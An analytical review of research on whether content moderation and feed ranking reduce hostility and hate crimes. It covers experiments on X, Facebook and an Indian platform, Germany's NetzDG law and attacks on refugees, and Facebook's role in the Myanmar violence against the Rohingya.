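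Views are the better measure if hate works by persuading readers or by making hatred seem acceptable. Posts matter more to someone who receives abuse, since an abusive reply is still a threat even if only its target reads it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute for 2022, because Twitter didn't display view counts until that December. The doubling of likes makes a large fall in views less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the people who still see hateful posts may be the ones most inclined to like them.

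### No link to attacks so far

No study appears to have linked either Meta's or X's withdrawal to a change in offline violence. Such a study would be difficult because Meta loosened its hate speech rules everywhere on the same day, so no country can serve as an unaffected comparison. Researchers would have to compare places where many people use Facebook with places where few do, as Müller and Schwarz did in Germany. In the United States, they would also have to separate the effect of the new rules from that of a new president, whose immigration and policing policies could change the number of attacks in the same places. Studying the effect of Musk's purchase of Twitter poses a similar problem, since it came less than two weeks before the 2022 midterm elections.

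## Testing whether a changed feed reduces hostility between groups

Attacks are too rare to measure in most trials, so researchers who change people's feeds usually ask them how they feel about the other side. Most of these trials concern Democrats and Republicans, and only a few concern ethnic or religious groups.

### Moving hostile political posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested how seeing more or fewer hostile political posts affects people on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension reordered each participant's feed before it appeared on the screen.

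Their software first picked out the political posts. A large language model then gave each one a score from 0 to 8, with a point for each of these attitudes that the post expressed:

- hostility toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
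- social distance from the other side
- a biased reading of political facts

The researchers treated a post as hostile if it scored 4 or more. Hostility in this sense is different from toxicity. A calm post arguing that the other party's voters are traitors, that nobody should work with them and that their election win should be ignored might score 4 without containing an insult. A post full of swearing about a referee would not get a score, because it isn't political.

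The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Americans completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts, and the treated group saw 23% more.

Participants then rated the other party on a feeling scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Ratings that participants gave inside the feed during the week showed similar shifts, of 3.2 degrees warmer and 2.6 degrees colder.

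The confidence interval for the 2.1-degree estimate runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The published figure is probably somewhat too high, since an estimate below about 2 degrees would not have been statistically significant. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants also said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

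We don't know how long the effect lasts, because the final survey came the day after the trial ended. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey. Their warmer feelings toward the other party may also have faded soon afterwards.

### Six months with a different ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, apart from a control group that kept the normal feeds. They tested five algorithms:

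- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
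- The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. People felt a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5-degree change as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier trial, but the earlier figure covers only feelings toward the other party, so the effect here was smaller than the comparison suggests.

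Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that also included comfort with having friends from each party. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithms had no effect. The researchers equate the 1.5-degree drop with two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, at 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, polarization has risen by 24 degrees over four decades, and the algorithms reversed about 6% of that.

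Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers registered ten main outcomes, which gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the outcomes are independent. All five algorithms seemed to reduce polarization, which is encouraging, but the researchers compared them with the same control group. If that group became more polarized by chance, all five would look better than they were.

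The second algorithm, which moved toxic posts down, reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The first, which only moved constructive posts up, had no significant effect. The difference between the two algorithms was not itself significant, so these results don't establish that demoting toxic posts matters. Adding news reduced polarization by about as much (0.044) without removing anything.

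The effect might be larger if a platform changed the feed for everyone. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it couldn't change what participants' friends saw or give politicians a reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to be positive, but their trial couldn't measure them.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics worked with Meta on experiments around the 2020 US election and, according to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), had unprecedented access to the company's data and algorithms. In separate experiments, they put people's feeds in chronological order, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, none of these changes detectably affected polarization. They also cite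 a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues, in which switching X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change affective polarization either.

Piccardi and colleagues argue that such changes are too indirect. A chronological feed orders posts by time, whether or not they are hostile, so people may see about as much hostility as before. Showing fewer posts from like-minded sources removes friendly posts along with hostile ones. To test whether hostile content polarizes people, an experiment has to change how much of it they see.

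Alternatively, no feed may be able to affect hostility very much. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* points out that polarization in the United States had been growing for 20 years before social media, and that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan hostility. The two positive trials are consistent with this possibility because their effects were small.

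### Random posts on an Indian platform

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a feed change in India, where hateful posts often target a religious minority. The platform, which the study calls TipTop, resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users in the country. From February to December 2023, it showed 2 million randomly chosen users a random selection of posts instead of a personalized feed. Another 6 million kept the usual algorithm. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version and counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.2 on Perspective. Most of the toxic political posts were anti-Muslim.

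In the first month, the average user with a random feed saw 14 toxic posts instead of 19. Users who had seen the most toxic content before the trial saw about half as much as similar users in the control group, but those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10. Personalization had been showing more hateful posts to people who liked them and fewer to people who didn't, and the random feed ended this. The average user also spent 35% less time on TipTop, so few companies would adopt such a feed voluntarily.

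Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they viewed. Kalra estimates that the chance of someone sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%, and concludes that people seek out content that matches their tastes. Users with a random feed searched more, but posts found through search made up only 0.004% of all shares, so searching can't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that some people want to forward a certain number of toxic posts to their WhatsApp groups, and will do so whether the feed shows them ten or five.

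More than 8,000 users answered surveys, and those with a random feed had the same political attitudes as the control group. The surveys were large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points, but not a shift as small as the one on X. The average user in the Indian trial also saw only five fewer toxic posts in a month, whereas people in the X trial saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day. Users in the Indian trial could still see plenty of hate elsewhere, because they had previously spent less than 15 minutes a day on TipTop, and the average Indian user spends well over two hours a day on social media. The trial is therefore weak evidence that hateful posts have no effect on attitudes.

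### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

Feelings between ethnic groups may respond differently from those between parties. People choose their party but are born into their ethnic group, so a voter may blame a party's supporters for their views in a way that would make less sense with an ethnic group. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) studied Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They asked a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, which killed more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys.

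People who left Facebook for a week regarded other ethnic groups less favorably, by 0.24 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected their views to improve. They gave the other groups colder ratings on the feeling scale and seemed less willing to cooperate with them, but their opinion of the groups' character hardly changed. They also felt less anxious.

Asimovic and colleagues think the explanation is whom people talked to instead. Those who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, in a week when many conversations turn to the war. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, they would have heard almost entirely from their own side. Leaving Facebook cut people off from plenty of nationalist abuse, but also from what acquaintances in other groups were saying, which they could have followed because Bosnia's three main groups easily understand each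 other's language.

To test this, the researchers used the 2013 census to divide participants by how ethnically mixed their towns were. Leaving Facebook clearly worsened people's views of other groups in the less mixed towns but had no effect in the more mixed ones. This fits the explanation, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and each half was small because only 353 people completed the trial. The census also can't show whether neighbours from different groups meet. *The enduring power of social context*, which uses a survey of Bosniaks and Serbs from 2003 and 2004, suggests that the effect of contact after the war also depended on how much opportunity the groups had to mix before the war.

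More people dropped out of the group that had to leave Facebook, which could have biased the result. However, those who dropped out looked similar in both groups. *New research on Facebook use in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Hendrix, 2021) reports the researchers' warning that people who actively spread hatred would probably not join a study run by an American university. The trial may therefore show how Facebook affects ordinary users but miss the people most likely to be violent.

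Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the trial in Cyprus and found no overall effect on views of the other group. Among the people who took part in 2021, the effect of leaving Facebook depended on how diverse their offline contacts were, as in Bosnia. This gives the contact explanation some support from a second country, but only in part of the sample. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics describes a far larger test in *Deactivation Experiment*. As of late 2025, researchers were planning to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks.

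Leaving Facebook, like an internet shutdown, removes friendly posts along with hateful ones, so the Bosnian result doesn't show that moderation backfires. But if a platform closes a local group where Serbs and Bosniaks quarrel but also trade tools and football news, it might remove the only contact some of them have with each other. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts made users lonelier, so even a filter aimed at those posts can cut people off from others.

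### Whether a few degrees could mean fewer attacks

Researchers disagree about whether dislike of the other side leads to violence. Someone who sees the other party as an enemy may find it easier to excuse an attack on its members. Stray and colleagues cite a conflict resolution textbook for the view that this kind of polarization can end in violence. They also cite Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) and a 2024 book by Druckman and colleagues, which found limited evidence that such polarization makes people support violence or abandon democratic norms. Tens of millions of Americans dislike the other party and hardly any attack anyone, so dislike is at most one of several causes.

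Participants in the six-month trial also said when, if ever, it is acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders, and how far violence is justified in pursuing their own party's goals. The algorithms reduced polarization but had no significant effect on these answers. If the trial measured support for violence about as precisely as polarization, the smallest change it could reliably detect was about 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed one as small as the effect on polarization.

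Support for violence may depend more on fear of the other side than on dislike of it. Stray and colleagues took some of their questions from a 2022 paper by Mernyk and colleagues, which reports that correcting Americans' mistaken beliefs about the other party reduces support for partisan violence. This doesn't mean that warmer feelings would have the same effect. The five algorithms did not significantly change how violent people thought the other party was, so the trial can't show what would happen if a feed made each side less afraid.

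Even if hostility does lead to violence, the effect of a small drop in average hostility depends on whose hostility changes. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only the most hostile person in every 100,000 is ready to commit violence. The table shows three ways a feed could reduce average hostility by about as much as in the six-month trial.

| How hostility changes | Average change, in standard deviations | Number of people ready to commit violence |
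|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes 0.027 less hostile | −0.027 | Down 11% |
| The most hostile 1% stay the same, and everyone else becomes 0.027 less hostile | −0.027 | No change |
| The most hostile 1% become 0.1 more hostile, and everyone else becomes 0.027 less hostile | −0.026 | Up by more than half |

The first row is the best reason to take small shifts seriously, because when a whole population moves slightly, the number of people at the extreme changes by a much larger percentage. But a survey could hardly distinguish the three rows, and the third is possible if a platform's action enrages the people it targets. Feeling scales measure extremes especially poorly, because a man who detests refugees and a man who is planning to burn down their shelter may both answer 0. Counting attacks would show which row is right, but a randomized trial would need to record more than 2,000 of them to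 detect an 11% fall.

Attitudes matter even less when soldiers act on orders, as in the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya. IGCC's *Social media alone isn't making us more intolerant* reports that Facebook users in Myanmar were less intolerant than people offline. Facebook may not be the reason, since people who get online early are often younger and better educated.

Attacks can also fall without any change in attitudes, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues found under Germany's Network Enforcement Act. A trial that shows no change on a feeling scale therefore doesn't prove that moderation failed to prevent violence.

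## Measuring hate crimes: Germany's Network Enforcement Act

The most direct evidence that stricter moderation reduces attacks comes from Germany, where a 2017 law introduced heavy fines for large platforms that left illegal hate online. Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied the law's effects on tweets about refugees and on attacks against them. Attacks fell more in places with many far-right Facebook users, but the headline figure of 1% is misleading, and the law may not have caused the whole difference.

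### What the law required

The German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, in June 2017, and it took effect on 1 October, according to Eurozine's *No freedom to hate*. From January 2018, violations could bring fines of up to €50 million. The law covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter. Platforms had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a user reporting them and had seven days to decide harder cases.

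The act did not require platforms to search for hate themselves. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) describes how cumbersome reporting was on Twitter. Users had to pick a special menu option, name the section of the criminal code that the tweet violated, and acknowledge that false reports broke Twitter's rules. Platforms typically checked a reported post against their own rules first and could delete it worldwide if it broke them. If it broke only German law, they blocked it in Germany.

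A platform risked a fine for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision. As of September 2021, the only fine in force was €5 million against Facebook for a faulty compliance report.

Because the law relied on users to find posts and largely on people to review them, it is more a test of stricter moderation than of automation. Facebook was also using software to find hate speech at the time. In the third quarter of 2019, only 19% of the violating content that Facebook found came from user reports, compared with 56% on Instagram. If Facebook's classifiers improved around the time of the law, the study could not separate their effect from the law's.

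The law's effect on moderation is disputed. Twitter received close to 500,000 reports under the law in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets. But Twitter told researchers that the law had not increased deletions, because Twitter's own rules already banned most of the illegal content. Platforms had a reason to attribute deletions to their own rules, since deleting a post under those rules avoided the law's consequences.

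The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced the German law. HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, found in *1 Jahr DSA* (2025) that illegal posts often stayed up too long or were never removed, even after users reported them.

### Less toxic tweets about refugees

To measure the law's effect online, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used Perspective to score tweets containing the German word for "refugee". They compared the change in toxicity among users likely to post hate with the change among other users. Toxicity fell by 0.073, or 19% of the average, among users who had been in the most toxic quarter before the law. It fell by 0.018, or about 5%, among followers of the AfD's Twitter account.

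A drop of 0.073 is about the difference between a tweet demanding that "refugee scum" be removed from Germany, which scores 0.92, and one saying that "these refugees" should get out, which scores 0.84. The second tweet is less abusive but makes the same demand.

The 19% figure is probably too high because of regression to the mean. Someone who posted two tweets about refugees before the law, both in a rage, would count as highly toxic. That person's next tweets would probably be milder even without a law. Since the researchers classified users by their tweets up to the start of the law, this drop would appear exactly when the law began.

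The estimated drop also grows as the definition of a toxic user gets stricter, from 0.080 for the top half of users to 0.183 for the top 5%. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but so would a law that mainly affected the worst offenders. The 5% figure for AfD followers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how toxic their earlier tweets were.

Both figures cover only surviving tweets, so part of the fall may come from deletions. A lower average also doesn't mean less hostile text in total, since AfD followers posted more surviving tweets about refugees after the law, compared with other users.

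### The comparison with Austria

Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria, where people also speak German but the law did not apply. They studied Twitter users in Germany who supported the AfD and users outside Germany who supported Austria's far-right Freedom Party. The 2023 version of their paper covers more than 160,000 tweets from July 2016 to June 2019.

In tweets about migration and religion, the intensity of hate fell by about 2 percentage points more in Germany than in Austria, or 6% to 11% of the average. The number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, about one fewer per user every three months. Tweets about other topics didn't change. The comparison with Austria supports the 5% estimate for AfD followers, since neither is based on users selected for their earlier toxicity.

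The comparison has its own weaknesses. In the 2021 version, Andres and Slivko could assign only 1,337 users to a country. They also found that the law affected some users outside Germany, which would make the estimate too low. Austria's Freedom Party joined the government at nearly the same time, in December 2017, and its supporters may have begun to tweet differently once their party was in power.

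Deletion alone probably doesn't explain the 11% fall. In a field experiment by Jiménez Durán, which Andres and Slivko cite, Twitter deleted 3.5% of the hateful tweets reported for the experiment and 2.1% of the others. If reporting a tweet makes so little difference, most of the fall must have another cause, such as users toning down their tweets or leaving Twitter. Andres and Slivko favour self-censorship as the explanation. However, Jiménez Durán found no sign of it among users whose tweets Twitter had deleted, so any deterrent effect probably came from publicity about the law.

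### Attacks in places with more and fewer AfD followers

To find out whether the law also reduced attacks, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared German municipalities before and after it took effect. They estimated this regression:

asinh(attacksᵢₜ) = θ × (AfD usersᵢ × afterₜ) + β × (controlsᵢ × afterₜ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Here, i is one of 4,466 municipalities and t is one of the 16 quarters from 2016 to 2019. "AfD users" is the number of people per resident who had interacted with the party's Facebook page, and "after" is 1 from the last quarter of 2017 and 0 before. The municipality term γᵢ removes lasting differences between places, such as one city always having more attacks. The quarter term δₜ removes changes that affect all of Germany equally, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained variation. The inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh, is similar to a logarithm but is also defined when there are no attacks.

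The coefficient θ measures how much further attacks fell in places with more AfD users. The researchers estimated it at −0.009 for each standard deviation of AfD users, with a standard error of 0.002. One standard deviation is only about two identified users per 10,000 residents, and the average is three. These users stand in for a larger far-right audience whose home towns the researchers couldn't find. Because δₜ absorbs any effect that was the same everywhere, θ doesn't measure the total national effect.

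The result holds in several variations of the analysis. The estimate is −0.008 with all 19 additional controls and −0.010 when the researchers use AfD followers on Twitter instead of Facebook. Both assaults and property damage fell, so the result is less likely to come only from changes in the reporting of minor incidents. The study detected no effect on arson, but it could easily have missed one because arson is so rare. The effect was also larger where AfD users had posted more often on the party's page.

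### Why the effect isn't really 1%

Jiménez Durán and colleagues interpret −0.009 as a 1% reduction in attacks. This interpretation works only for large numbers, where asinh behaves like a logarithm. For example, a 1% drop from 100 attacks to 99 lowers asinh by 0.010. But the average municipality had only 0.14 attacks per quarter, and at least 86% of the quarterly counts were zero.

With counts this low, asinh mostly reflects whether a place had any attacks. A fall from one attack to none lowers asinh by 0.88. If the researchers had counted each attack as 10 units, the same fall would have lowered it by 3.0. A percentage change doesn't depend on the units, so −0.009 can't be read as one.

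The study's appendix repeats the analysis with the plain number of attacks, which is easier to interpret.

| Outcome | Change per standard deviation of AfD users | Average before the law | Change divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| asinh of attacks | −0.009 | 0.12 | −8% |
| Number of attacks | −0.022 | 0.19 | −12% |

The count version gives a reduction of about 12% of the average attack rate, with a confidence interval from roughly 6% to 17%. This helps explain how 10,080 incidents could yield such a precise result, since that many can be enough to detect a 12% fall, though too few to detect a 1% fall.

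A larger effect can be harder to believe. The researchers call a 1% effect plausible because hateful content from AfD followers fell by 5%. They also cite their earlier work, where an extra standard deviation of AfD users was associated with a 10% higher chance of an attack in a given week. An effect of 12% would mean that a 5% fall in toxicity had eliminated that entire association. The law may have reduced people's exposure to hateful content by more than 5%, for example if platforms removed the most widely shared posts, but another cause may also have contributed.

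### A national decline could look like an effect of the law

Municipalities with many AfD users had far more attacks to begin with. Over the whole period, the 25% of municipalities with the most AfD users averaged 0.33 attacks per quarter, compared with 0.04 for the 25% with the fewest. Attacks were also falling across Germany. The study's averages imply a drop of about 45%, from 0.19 per municipality per quarter before the law to roughly 0.10 afterwards.

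Suppose attacks fell by 45% everywhere, for reasons unrelated to the law. Places that started at 0.40 attacks per quarter would have 0.18 fewer, while places that started at 0.05 would have 0.02 fewer. The regression compares absolute changes, so it could attribute the difference of 0.16 to the law. Using asinh doesn't solve this, because the asinh of a small count is close to the count itself.

Controls remove part of the problem. Larger towns tend to have more attacks and more AfD users, and the regression allows attacks to change differently in large and small towns after the law. But a small gap in attacks might remain between towns with more and fewer AfD users. If each additional standard deviation of AfD users was still associated with 0.05 more attacks per quarter before the law, a 45% fall in attacks everywhere would produce the whole estimate of −0.022.

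The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the period before the law. Attacks spiked in early 2016 and then fell. If places with many AfD users simply had further to fall, the gap between them and other places should already have been shrinking before the law. The researchers found no such trend. Their estimates for the quarters before the law are close to zero, and leaving out the first quarter of 2016 doesn't change the result.

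The study doesn't report a Poisson regression, which would test the explanation directly because it compares percentage changes and can handle zeros. Until someone runs one, the evidence favours a real difference between places, but its size is uncertain.

### The refugee crisis and the 2017 election

Something other than the law, such as the end of the refugee crisis, might have reduced attacks specifically in places with many AfD users. Jiménez Durán and colleagues reply that the flow of refugees had slowed sharply by March 2016, more than a year before the law, and that controlling for the number of refugees in each place does not change the result.

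The federal election is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it took place in September 2017, days before the law took effect. The researchers controlled for the results of every major party. Places with more AfD voters had a relative increase in attacks after the law, with a coefficient of +0.036 per standard deviation of the party's vote share. If the end of the campaign or of the refugee crisis had calmed far-right areas in general, attacks should have fallen there.

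This is a good reply, but it also shows that far-right areas were changing for reasons other than moderation. The coefficient for AfD voters is four times as large as the one for AfD Facebook users and has the opposite sign. The estimate therefore depends on how well the controls separate places with many AfD Facebook users from places with many AfD voters, two closely related groups.

They argue that any rival explanation would have to reduce attacks where the AfD had many Facebook users, increase them where it had many voters, and leave other Facebook users unaffected. A less heated refugee debate on Facebook could produce much of this pattern. Müller and Schwarz found that attacks rose most in places with many AfD page users when the party's page posted heavily about refugees. If the page turned to other subjects after the election, attacks would fall most in those places, even without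 moderation.

The number of tweets about refugees didn't drop after the law, which counts against this explanation. But the study doesn't show how often the AfD's Facebook page discussed refugees after the election, so the question remains open.

The timing also raises a small doubt. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) describes the law's effects as "instant", but platforms didn't face fines until January 2018. They may have started complying early to be ready.

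In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán call the study "direct causal evidence" that moderation can reduce offline violence. That claim is too strong because the study's comparison depends so much on its controls. They do caution that similar policies may not have the same results in other countries.

### Germany compared with other countries

Since the comparison between municipalities can't give a national total, Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared Germany with 21 other countries. They built a "synthetic Germany", an average of those countries weighted to match Germany's hate crime rate from 2009 to 2016. The estimated effect is any gap between the two rates after the law.

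From 2018 to 2020, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 residents each year than its synthetic version. The difference is about 250 hate crimes a year, or a sixth of the 2016 rate. The estimate covers hate crimes against all groups, not only refugees.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other countries, as if it had passed the law. None had a fall as striking as Germany's, which gives a p-value of 1 in 22, or 0.045. But when the researchers counted rises as well as falls, four other countries had changes at least as striking, and the p-value was 0.23. The estimated fall also varies a lot. Leaving out one particular country reduces it to about 120 hate crimes a year, while extending the data to 2021 raises it to about 710.

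Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany, although removing it doesn't weaken the result. A bigger problem is that Germany's hate crime rate doubled between 2014 and 2016, as more than a million refugees arrived, while Lithuania took in very few. Even if Lithuania's rate had moved similarly until 2016, it would not show how quickly violence in Germany would have subsided without the law. The researchers found no comparable drop in German homicides, which makes a general fall in violence less likely. But refugee arrivals had not driven homicides up in the same way, so this check can't rule out that anti-refugee violence was returning to normal.

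Critics of the law also cite national figures. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, notes that German intelligence reported a sharp rise in right-wing extremist sympathizers between 2018 and 2019, and that antisemitic incidents increased. But extremism might have grown even faster without the law, and the fall of roughly 45% in attacks on refugees is equally weak evidence in the law's favour.

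### Whether the law made attacks harder to coordinate

Jiménez Durán and colleagues base the coordination explanation mainly on the gap between their estimates for attacks by several people (−0.002) and attacks by one person (−0.001).

Both numbers are rounded to a single digit, so the real ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. Attacks by several people were also more common before the law. Their rounded average was 0.01 on the asinh scale, compared with 0.00 for attacks by one person. If the unrounded averages were 0.008 and 0.004, both kinds of attack would have fallen by the same 25%, and the law would have had no special effect on groups.

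The researchers could determine the number of attackers for only 9% of incidents, or about 900. These were probably attacks that somebody saw. People rarely see who breaks a window at night, so the result may not apply to property damage, which makes up most of the list.

They also cite a fall in threatening language on Twitter among the most toxic users, where regression to the mean is a problem. AfD followers' tweets about refugees were no less threatening after the law. If public threats had helped AfD supporters coordinate, we would expect those threats to have decreased.

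Survey data make a broad change in attitudes an unlikely explanation. Between 2016 and 2018, attitudes toward refugees didn't improve more among people who used social media at least weekly than among people who used it less or not at all. On an index from 0 to 1, the difference in change was −0.008, and the confidence interval rules out a relative improvement of more than about 0.004. The estimate for AfD voters is much less precise, and its confidence interval includes improvements of up to about 0.03.

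The survey compared all regular social media users with everyone else. Most of those users probably saw little anti-refugee hate, so the survey could have missed a change in attitudes among the few who saw a lot. The law may also have weakened signalling, which would reduce attacks without changing attitudes and would probably reduce attacks by groups more than attacks by individuals.

### Displacement to Telegram and WhatsApp

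If the law drove extremists into private chats, they could plan attacks there instead. Campbell (2025) argues in *Echo Chambers in Encryption*, a student poster at Chapman University, that the law did drive them there. The poster uses a survey of 5,119 German voters from before the 2021 federal election. Voters who used social media for politics had nearly twice the odds of supporting the AfD. The link was strongest for private messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, while people who used Instagram for politics were less likely to support the party.

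Nearly doubling the odds is a large difference. If 10% of other voters supported the AfD, about 18% of politically active social media users would. But a single survey from 2021 can't show that anyone switched apps because of a 2017 law. AfD supporters may have preferred private messaging before the law, or they may have joined Telegram during the pandemic, when it became popular with opponents of lockdowns. To detect displacement, researchers would need to know which apps the same people used before and after the law, preferably with Austrians as a comparison group. Supporting a party is also very different from being ready to attack someone.

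In *The German Far Right Online*, a report for the extremism research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Matlach and Hammer (2024) followed 1,032 far-right, conspiracist and anti-lockdown accounts in 2021 and 2022. Telegram was a central place for these groups to exchange ideas, including hateful messages. But far-right accounts on the large platforms also gained followers and engagement, so Telegram supplemented those platforms more than it replaced them.

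Some people seem to have used alternatives to Twitter because of its moderation and come back when it weakened. In the last quarter of 2022, after Musk bought Twitter and loosened its rules, far-right accounts there gained followers, while links to Gettr, a less moderated alternative, fell sharply. Matlach and Hammer describe this only as a correlation.

Ordinary users do not appear to have abandoned the regulated platforms. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared visits to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with visits to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and in 35 other countries. After the law, the regulated platforms gained about 8% more users in Germany than this comparison predicted. But a few thousand committed extremists could have left without noticeably changing that figure.

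If the law did reduce attacks, displacement had not cancelled out its effect by the end of 2019, when the data on attacks ends. Telegram became more important to the German far right during the pandemic, which began just afterwards. Repeating the municipal comparison with attacks from 2020 onwards could show whether the reduction lasted, although lockdowns would make those years hard to compare with earlier ones.

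## Judging a case without a control group: Facebook in Myanmar

Researchers could study the German law by comparing thousands of towns before and after it took effect. No such comparison is possible in Myanmar, because Facebook tightened its moderation across the whole country in stages, mostly after the army had driven out the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. We therefore have to judge what better moderation would have done from the order of events and from how the violence was organized.

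### Facebook's spread and the Mandalay riot

In 2011, about 1% of people in Myanmar had internet access. The price of a SIM card then fell from over a thousand dollars to about one dollar by 2014, according to *The Effect of Facebook’s Content Moderation on Hate Crime in Myanmar*, a master's thesis at Central European University (Ja, 2023). Most of the new users went online mainly through Facebook, which had 7.5 million users in Myanmar by November 2015 and 18 million by 2018 (the later figure is from K4DM's *Deadly Posts*, 2025).

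The Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) describes how Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement, used Facebook to recruit members, raise money and organize protests. It gathers the recollections of digital rights activists who had been warning Facebook since 2012. They saw the company's response firsthand, but they were also its critics.

In July 2014, a rumour that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist girl set off a riot in Mandalay. Wirathu, a prominent monk in Ma Ba Tha, had shared the rumour on Facebook. Two people died, and police later found the accusation was false. The authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, so we can't tell which measure helped end the riot, if either did.

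The Mandalay riot is the clearest case in Myanmar of a particular post leading to violence. Stopping it would have required someone who read Burmese to see the rumour within hours and suspect it was false. In May 2014, Facebook told the activists it had one Burmese-speaking reviewer. It had four by the November 2015 election, or one for every 1.9 million users.

Users could report posts in Burmese from the end of 2014, but Facebook had hardly anyone to read the reports. It often closed them without a review and told users that the post didn't break its rules. When activists flagged a dangerous post directly, the company usually deleted only that copy, although people in Myanmar mostly spread posts by copying and pasting them. In mid-2017, Facebook still had no classifier for Burmese. About 90% of phones in the country used a nonstandard encoding for Burmese letters, which made automatic detection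 harder.

### The attacks of 2017

On 25 August 2017, an armed Rohingya group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts in northern Rakhine, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours, the army began attacking Rohingya villages. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported in September 2018 that soldiers, often joined by local men, had killed and raped villagers, burned their homes, and destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages. The mission called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. By mid-August 2018, nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

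Rumours of further attacks spread on Facebook during those weeks. Chain messages on Messenger, its chat service, warned both communities that violence would break out on 11 September. Victoire Rio, who worked for a technology organization in Myanmar, alerted Facebook two days earlier and barely got a reply. Mark Zuckerberg later claimed that the company's systems had prevented violence. Activists objected in an open letter, and Facebook apologized. Like many claims that moderation failed, Zuckerberg's claim was weak because nobody knew what would have happened otherwise.

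### What the UN investigators found

In March 2018, the mission's chair said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported. The mission's September report was more careful. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", but added that the extent to which posts had led to violence still had to be examined. Facebook could not give the mission figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

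Better evidence about who was posting came from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that prepares evidence for courts. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) covers 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. Some were about celebrities and popular culture, with no visible link to the army. But the pages shared administrators and often posted the same material within minutes of each other, and some posts came from internet addresses that the army also used. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. They counted 10,485 items of hate speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), or about 57 a day.

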